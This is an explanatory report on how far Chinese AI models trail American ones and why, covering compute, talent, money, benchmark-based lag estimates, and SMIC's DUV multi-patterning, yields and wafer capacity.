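# Chinese chipmaking limits and the debate over why Chinese AI labs trail the frontier

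## What could be holding Chinese AI labs back

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to figures TIME took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Observers disagree about the cause. The usual explanation is hardware, because China makes too few advanced chips and American export rules bar it from buying the best. Other explanations include a shortage of people with the right experience, methods that the leading labs keep secret, and a lack of money and paying customers.

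### How a lab makes a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. In pre-training, the lab runs the model over trillions of words of text. The model predicts each piece of text from what came before, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. This takes enormous computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and a large training run needs about 10^24 to 10^26 of them.

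Post-training turns the text-predictor into something useful. The lab shows the model examples of good answers. It also has the model attempt problems and reinforces the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depend heavily on it. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model.

The final training run, which consists of pre-training and post-training, produces the model a lab releases. Most of the spending comes earlier. A lab tests an idea on a small model, then on a bigger one, and drops it if the gains disappear. Epoch AI notes that people in the industry often call these trials "derisking runs". The lab also generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that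 final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese labs. Nearly all the rest went to experiments in a broad sense. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, their share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending.

### Accelerators and the firms behind them

AI labs rely on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Besides calculating quickly, a good accelerator must fetch data from its memory fast enough to keep busy (memory bandwidth) and exchange results with thousands of other chips during training without long waits (interconnect bandwidth). *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compared the leading products of mid-2025. Nvidia's B200 could do about 2,250 trillion operations a second, compared with about 750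 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The B200 also had more than twice the memory bandwidth, and its links to other chips were more than twice as fast as Huawei's newest links. Nvidia also has CUDA, software that programmers have refined for over fifteen years, while developers often complain that Huawei's equivalent crashes and lacks documentation.

The number of chips a lab has affects how long it takes to train a model. Nvidia's older H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and might average a quarter of that in a real training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a figure of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model. Ten thousand H100s would take about nineteen days to do that much computation, while a thousand would take six months.

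Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, is named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC makes the H200, a successor to the H100, on its 4 nm process, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, supply high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed beside the processor. Toolmakers equip the factories, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for printing the finest circuits. According to WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, none of these stages can replace another, so a stoppage at any stage halts production.

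China has its own firms at every stage. Huawei and Cambricon design accelerators, SMIC and Hua Hong run foundries, CXMT makes memory, and SMEE, NAURA and AMEC build tools. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that manufacturing is the weakest stage for now, because ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China and the foundries have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment.

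### The labs

DeepSeek, the maker of R1, belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of what were then Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and rents computing power to other labs. Moonshot is a start-up best known for its Kimi models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and earned almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue by running them on its customers' own machines. Meituan, mainly a food-delivery company, has built a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, only a small part of which are used on any one piece of text. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) note in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that companies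 outside the AI industry build their own models more often in China than elsewhere. The other main developers are ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and MiniMax, which sells companion and video apps, though China has dozens more. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts this changing group of leading labs with three dominant American ones.

Those three are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also have very large stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each lab's computing capacity at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The error bars are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere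 from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies.

### Four explanations

**Too little hardware.** Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI, though Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and wants the United States to stay ahead. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, reach a similar conclusion by ruling out shortages of talent, electricity and data. China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity, and has the same access to public text on the internet.

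Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts it at ten times and estimates that this advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. The seven-month lag is much shorter, so either Alexander overestimates the value of the advantage or Chinese labs make up some of the difference in other ways. National totals are also a poor guide to any one lab's compute, because many companies share them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%.

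**Chinese labs may have too few people with the right experience.** The claim is that few of China's many AI researchers have spent years training models at the largest scale. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) treats competition for researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as increasingly central. Job advertisements offer some support for the claim. Wu and colleagues found that American labs ask for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese labs for 1.6. But they counted advertisements with no stated requirement as zero years, and the Chinese average is 3.4 among those that name a figure. Chinese firms also recruit heavily on campuses, with government encouragement, so the numbers may reflect a preference for young graduates as much as a shortage of experienced staff.

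Pay is perhaps better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American labs can also outbid almost anyone for senior staff. But DeepSeek itself is evidence on the other side, since CSIS reports that its technical staff appear to have trained almost entirely in China.

**Undisclosed methods** are the techniques, data recipes and engineering knowledge that a lab uses and does not publish. Outsiders can't measure them, but they sometimes come to light. According to CSIS, American firms had already discovered some of the much-admired innovations that DeepSeek published in 2024 and early 2025, and had kept them secret. This confirms that such secrets exist, but also that a good lab can rediscover them.

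Alexander doubts that secrecy holds Chinese labs back much. He argues in his Astral Codex Ten post that each country soon picks up or steals most of the other's advances. Researchers have reproduced some advances quickly. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs had reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI, which collected both examples, still doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leaders also copy the followers.

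**Too little money and demand** may also hold Chinese labs back. Chan says Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhipu and MiniMax each spent around $200 million or less on research compute over a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Wang also points to weak consumer spending in China and entrepreneurs' fear of the state. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and robots than about building human-level AI first. If so, "race" may not be the right word for the competition.

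### How the explanations feed one another

Hardly anyone believes in just one of these explanations. Labs need chips to run the experiments that yield new methods, and good researchers want to work where the chips and methods are, bringing their knowledge with them. In Freedom Frequency, Wang starts the same loop from revenue, which pays for salaries and compute, and he notes that Chinese researchers move to America partly for the compute. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the loop in reverse, with a lab short of chips getting through fewer rounds of trial and error and falling further behind with each one. The shortage of experience may itself come from the shortage of chips, since people can't learn to manage a training run on 100,000 accelerators without having that many.

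Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same rule held for a tenfold gap, the lab with more compute would do research a little over three times as fast.

### What each explanation predicts

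All four factors probably play some part, so it helps to ask which of them is binding. Economists call a constraint binding if easing it alone would change the result.

| If this binds | Labs with ample chips should | Looser export controls should | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | keep up | shrink the lag, once the new chips are running | the lag grows as the compute gap grows |
| Experience | trail, unless they hire veterans | do little at first | a lab catches up soon after hiring from the leaders |
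| Undisclosed methods | trail, unless they learn the methods | do little at first | new techniques take rivals a long time to reproduce |
| Money and demand | keep up, if they can also pay to use them | do little, because labs can't afford many more chips | rich parent companies trail less than start-ups |

If a Western company with plenty of chips and money still trailed the frontier, that would weaken both the hardware and the money explanations. It would not show whether the company lacked people or methods, which are hard to distinguish when researchers carry methods from job to job. The best way to distinguish them is to look at what happens after a method is published. If other labs can catch up using the written description, the method was the obstacle, but if they still can't make it work, they probably lack experienced people.

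Looser US export controls are an imperfect test of how much chips matter, because Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips to push Chinese labs towards domestic ones. Those restrictions could keep the lag from shrinking even if access to better chips would help.

A follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. A three-month delay in copying a model is therefore not evidence of secrecy, but a delay of a year or more might be, if the follower had enough chips to try.

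Denain and Wu propose looking instead at how labs divide their compute. A lab that can learn what works from the leaders should skip many experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. If the leaders' methods stay secret, the lab has to run those experiments itself, and its split should look more like a leader's. MiniMax's share for final runs, 22.6%, suggests that learning from the leaders is easy, but Zhipu's 12.3% doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, although that adjustment probably overcorrects. The comparison covers only three companies, which is too few to settle the question.

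All of these tests also require a measure of the lag, but published scores cover only the models that labs let people use. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie, who suspects that the gap may actually be widening, since American companies hold back many of their strongest models.

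## How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the lag by scoring all the models on one capability scale and counting the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. The scale usually combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the first publicly available closed model (one that its maker doesn't let people download) with at least that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September 2026. Raschka published on 3 December, 93 days later, so the lag was about three months.

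The measured lag depends on the date chosen. Moonshot launched the model in its own apps on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. The model became open-weight on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1, when Moonshot published its weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download. A lag keeps growing until the follower releases something better, so measuring on release day gives about the smallest lag possible.

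By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, but it is 31 points below the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that at launch Kimi was ahead of two American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder, on another Artificial Analysis index. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

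### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch takes the best Chinese score to date and calculates how long ago the best American model passed it, treating scores within one point as equal.

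This design gives longer lags than Raschka's because it includes the waits between Chinese releases. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every four months, each three months behind on release day, while the American labs improve steadily. The lag grows from three months at each release to seven just before the next, so it averages five months, while a chart of release days would show three.

The 14-month maximum was the lag behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Epoch's data end in December 2025, when the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, so the lag in December was about eight months.

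These scores are imprecise. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. That interval includes the scores of both OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and its GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag of any single model is therefore very uncertain, and the three-year average is more reliable.

For 2026, the gap between open and closed models can stand in for the gap between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI finds that the two gaps closely resemble each other, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. It estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or eight index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

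Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute for Chinese ones, though. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, less than half its figure for Chinese models. Part of the reason may be that Meta's Llama models were open-weight but American. One of them was 71 days behind at its release in Raschka's data. Looking only at open-weight models also leaves out closed Chinese models. Raschka's comparison doesn't cover Qwen4-Max, for example, which Alibaba launched in November 2026 without releasing its weights. Alibaba claims the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg.

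### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own evaluations of Chinese models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI uses a method from exam statistics that treats models as test-takers. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

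On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

V4's weaknesses were concentrated in a few places:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
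| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this set are not public either. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so its estimate of an eight-month lag is more believable.

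In its next full assessment, CAISI found a slightly shorter lag of six months. It judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

CAISI has evaluated Moonshot's models less completely. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3, the direct predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for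 the best American models. CAISI and AISI called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into a lag in months.

CAISI's latest evaluation, from 17 September 2026, also covers only hacking. CAISI ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

### Hacking ability

Cybersecurity has its own estimates, partly because governments worry about it most. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a version of its index for hacking alone. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

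The British figures are close to that. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a longer gap of six to 12 months for the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

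Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores probably understate what Moonshot could build. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. For GLM-5.2, the figures are 3.4 and six months. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared three measures of the gap between the United States and China and found that the longest was nearly five times the shortest.

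The size of the measured gap seems to depend largely on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This difference raises the suspicion that Chinese labs tune their models to the public tests, by training on similar questions or by keeping whichever version scores best. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could have a similar effect.

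Some evidence counts against singling out the Chinese labs. SPAR found that companies report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers get, with little difference between American and Chinese companies. But this comparison detects only inflated reporting, because a model trained on the public questions would score just as well when an outsider ran the test. The private tests may also measure different skills. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which labs are unlikely to have tuned for, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the open models about seven months behind.

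Labs also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which looks like near parity. The hacking tests, in which K3 failed all 41 tasks at the highest level, came a week later.

The measured lag also depends on which American models are counted. Raschka includes only those open to the public, and he warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams at first, so a measure limited to public models would exclude it. If American labs hold their models back for two months longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. Nobody outside the companies knows the real difference between these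 delays. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the lag at 12 to 18 months, longer than nearly all the outside estimates.

Finally, matching a benchmark score takes far less hardware than serving a model to millions of people, so a Chinese lab can be three months behind on a benchmark but much further behind as a business. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, with the model's thinking time set to the maximum. The result didn't depend on how many chips DeepSeek owned when CAISI tested it. To offer the public that quality, a lab needs enough chips to serve all its users at once. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

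### The lag since 2023

Chinese labs took 14 months to pass GPT-4. At the end of 2024 DeepSeek V3 was still almost ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came out only 130 days after a closed model with the same score, by Raschka's count. People disagreed about how much R1 had closed the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, another LessWrong post, argued that R1 never caught up with OpenAI's o1 on the post's chosen tests, and that no other open model had done so 11 months after o1 first appeared.

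The lag seems to have shortened again in 2026. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that the model's release had cut the lag from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar estimate using data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for the best closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. That projection is doubtful because it relies on extending two fitted lines, and Mozilla says that the gap resets with every release cycle.

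| Measure | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, China and US | 14 months (May 2024) | about 8 months (December 2025) | shorter than in 2024 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | 3 months (to October 2025) | 4 months (January–May 2026) | roughly steady |
| Artificial Analysis indices, on release day | almost 10 months (December 2024) | 2 months (November 2026) | shrinking |
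| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | perhaps shrinking, but only two models |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | shrank, then held steady |
| Private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* | smallest around January 2025 | 8–10 months | growing |

How much of the delay needs explaining depends on which estimate is right. Some delay is unavoidable, since even a lab that knew exactly how a frontier model was made would need time to train its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only two to three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leaves little further delay to explain by a shortage of chips, experience or methods. CAISI's estimate of six to eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves much more, though that model fell behind mostly on hacking and on tests that the labs hadn't seen.

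## SMIC: making advanced chips without the best machines

The argument that hardware holds Chinese labs back depends largely on SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest foundry. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes it as the only Chinese foundry with a 7 nm-class process. Chinese firms that can't buy from TSMC need SMIC to make their accelerators. SMIC can make advanced chips without EUV machines, but it is much less clear how many it makes and how many of them work.

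### Why EUV matters

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The light changes the film chemically, so the factory can wash part of it away and etch the pattern into the material underneath. A chip needs dozens of these patterned layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them.

Engineers call the distance from one line to the next the pitch. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is

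p = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ depends on the factory's process but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with a much lower NA of 0.33, the limit falls to about 20 nm.

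Factories can't quite reach these limits. The finest pitch they can print with a single DUV exposure is about 80 nm, while the finest wiring in SMIC's latest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm.

### Multi-patterning

SMIC gets below 80 nm by building one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches every other line, then prints the missing lines with a second exposure. The two sets have to line up to within a few nanometres, or some lines end up too close to their neighbours.

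The densest layers need a different method, called self-aligned double patterning. The factory prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges. Two thin walls of film remain where each ridge stood, so a pitch of 80 nm becomes 40 nm. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges is called quadruple patterning and can in principle reach 20 nm. The walls line up automatically, but they form only long parallel lines. The factory needs more exposures to cut the lines into separate wires, and it has to align those cuts.

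Repeated exposures slow production, because a machine that exposes a layer three times processes about a third as many wafers at that layer. Alignment errors also add up, and each extra step can ruin some chips. If each step left 99% of chips intact, 20 extra steps would leave only 82% intact.

TSMC's first 7 nm process and Intel's rough equivalent had already relied on DUV alone. Both companies then moved to EUV for later processes, while SMIC had to keep using DUV.

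### The Kirin chips

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor that SMIC made with its 7 nm-class N+2 process. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7.

SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, so the best public evidence comes from teardowns, in which analysts cut a chip open and measure it. TechInsights' teardown report *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a newer process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and found the process significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

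Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, published more of the measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, which compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process. The Kirin's lowest wiring layer has the 32.5 nm pitch, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning. The comparable layers on N6 needed only double patterning.

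The 32.5 nm figure is smaller than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, but this layer only connects transistors that sit next to each other. Density is a fairer comparison:

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | mature |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | in the Kirin 9030 |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | hypothetical next step, roughly equal to TSMC's 5 nm |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators |

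By this measure, "5 nm-class" is a generous description of N+3, which is about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. SMIC also got some of its density from layout instead of finer printing. For example, it saves space by placing the electrical contact for each transistor's gate directly on top of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that gap to Huawei's core designs, so the gap overstates SMIC's manufacturing disadvantage.

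### Yield

A phone processor is small and an AI accelerator is large, which makes the accelerator much harder to manufacture. If defects land on a wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that work is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A large die is a bigger target, so the yield falls exponentially with size.

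The number of dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is roughly πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A). The second term accounts for the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 dies of 400 mm².

SMIC doesn't publish D. If it were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a value assumed for illustration, a 665 mm² die would yield exp(−6.65 × 0.2), or about 26%, which gives 21 good dies per wafer. A 400 mm² die would yield about 45%, or 64 good dies. The table adds a die of 140 mm², about the size of the Kirin 9030, and two other assumed values of D.

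| Die area | Dies per wafer | Good dies if D = 0.1 | Good dies if D = 0.2 | Good dies if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² (phone chip) | 448 | 390 (87%) | 339 (76%) | 222 (50%) |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 96 (67%) | 64 (45%) | 19 (14%) |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 41 (51%) | 21 (26%) | 3 (4%) |

At D = 0.2, the wafer of 400 mm² dies has over 80% more working silicon than the wafer of 665 mm² dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei switched from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

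The formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and a designer can switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the die as a weaker product. But a die with no defects can still fail because it runs too slowly or needs too much power.

The main public figure for SMIC's yield on large dies comes from Bloomberg, which reported roughly 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon on N+2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If those dies were about 665 mm², that would imply a D of 0.24, close to the illustrative value. Tom's Hardware contrasts the 20% with yields above 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process, but yields are hard to compare without knowing the die sizes.

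There is less evidence about N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that yields would be too low for N+3 to be a viable way of making data-centre chips. Yet Epoch AI believes that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, one version of which was already in mass production by then. Both could be right if Huawei accepts poor yields, or if the smaller dies have helped enough. Teardowns can't settle the question because analysts only get chips that passed SMIC's tests.

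### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

The two best-known estimates of China's advanced chipmaking are far apart. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave an estimate of SMIC's capacity that they called conservative. Five months later, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure for the whole country, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

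| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Nikkei, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | China's output at 7 nm and potentially 5 nm |
| Starting level, wafers a month | 45,000 by the end of 2025 | fewer than 20,000 |
| Later level, wafers a month | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| Basis | the firm's own forecast | unnamed sources describing a national target |

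The two estimates conflict partly because capacity is what the installed machines could process, while output is what the factories finish. A new production line can take many months to reach full speed, and the same machines finish fewer wafers when a process needs more exposures. But Nikkei's figure covers all of China, so it should be the higher of the two. Unless one of the estimates is wrong, SMIC was using less than half of its advanced capacity.

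SMIC's results make a half-idle line look unlikely by the autumn of 2026. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives total capacity in the third quarter as 1.117 million wafers a month, counted as if they were all 200 mm across, and utilisation as 97.3%. The idle 2.7% is equivalent to about 13,000 wafers a month at 300 mm, so if SMIC counts its advanced lines in that total, they can't have had more unused capacity than that. The results don't show which estimate is better, because a small line running at full capacity would fit them as well as a large one.

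Even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for many accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with two dies in each. If SMIC made all of them as 400 mm² dies, it would need only about 4,000 wafers a month at D = 0.2, or about 13,000 at D = 0.5. So either yields are much worse than 45%, or most of the wafers go to other products, or something besides wafers is limiting Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues favour the last explanation. They forecast that by the end of 2025 the bottleneck would shift from SMIC to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

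SMIC may also stop accounting for most of China's advanced chipmaking capacity. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government is making SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group. Patel and colleagues describe factories they believe Huawei owns and runs, though when they wrote, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

### Who gets the wafers

Liang and Li (2026) write in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Huawei wants wafers for both its Ascend accelerators and its phones. Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, and ByteDance accounts for over half of its orders. Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads are competing for the same market.

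Phone processors compete strongly with AI accelerators for SMIC's capacity because they use wafers efficiently. At D = 0.2, one wafer yields 339 phone processors or 32 accelerators with two 400 mm² dies each. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense, but they thought this could change quickly. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still order processors from TSMC, so China doesn't need SMIC to make them.

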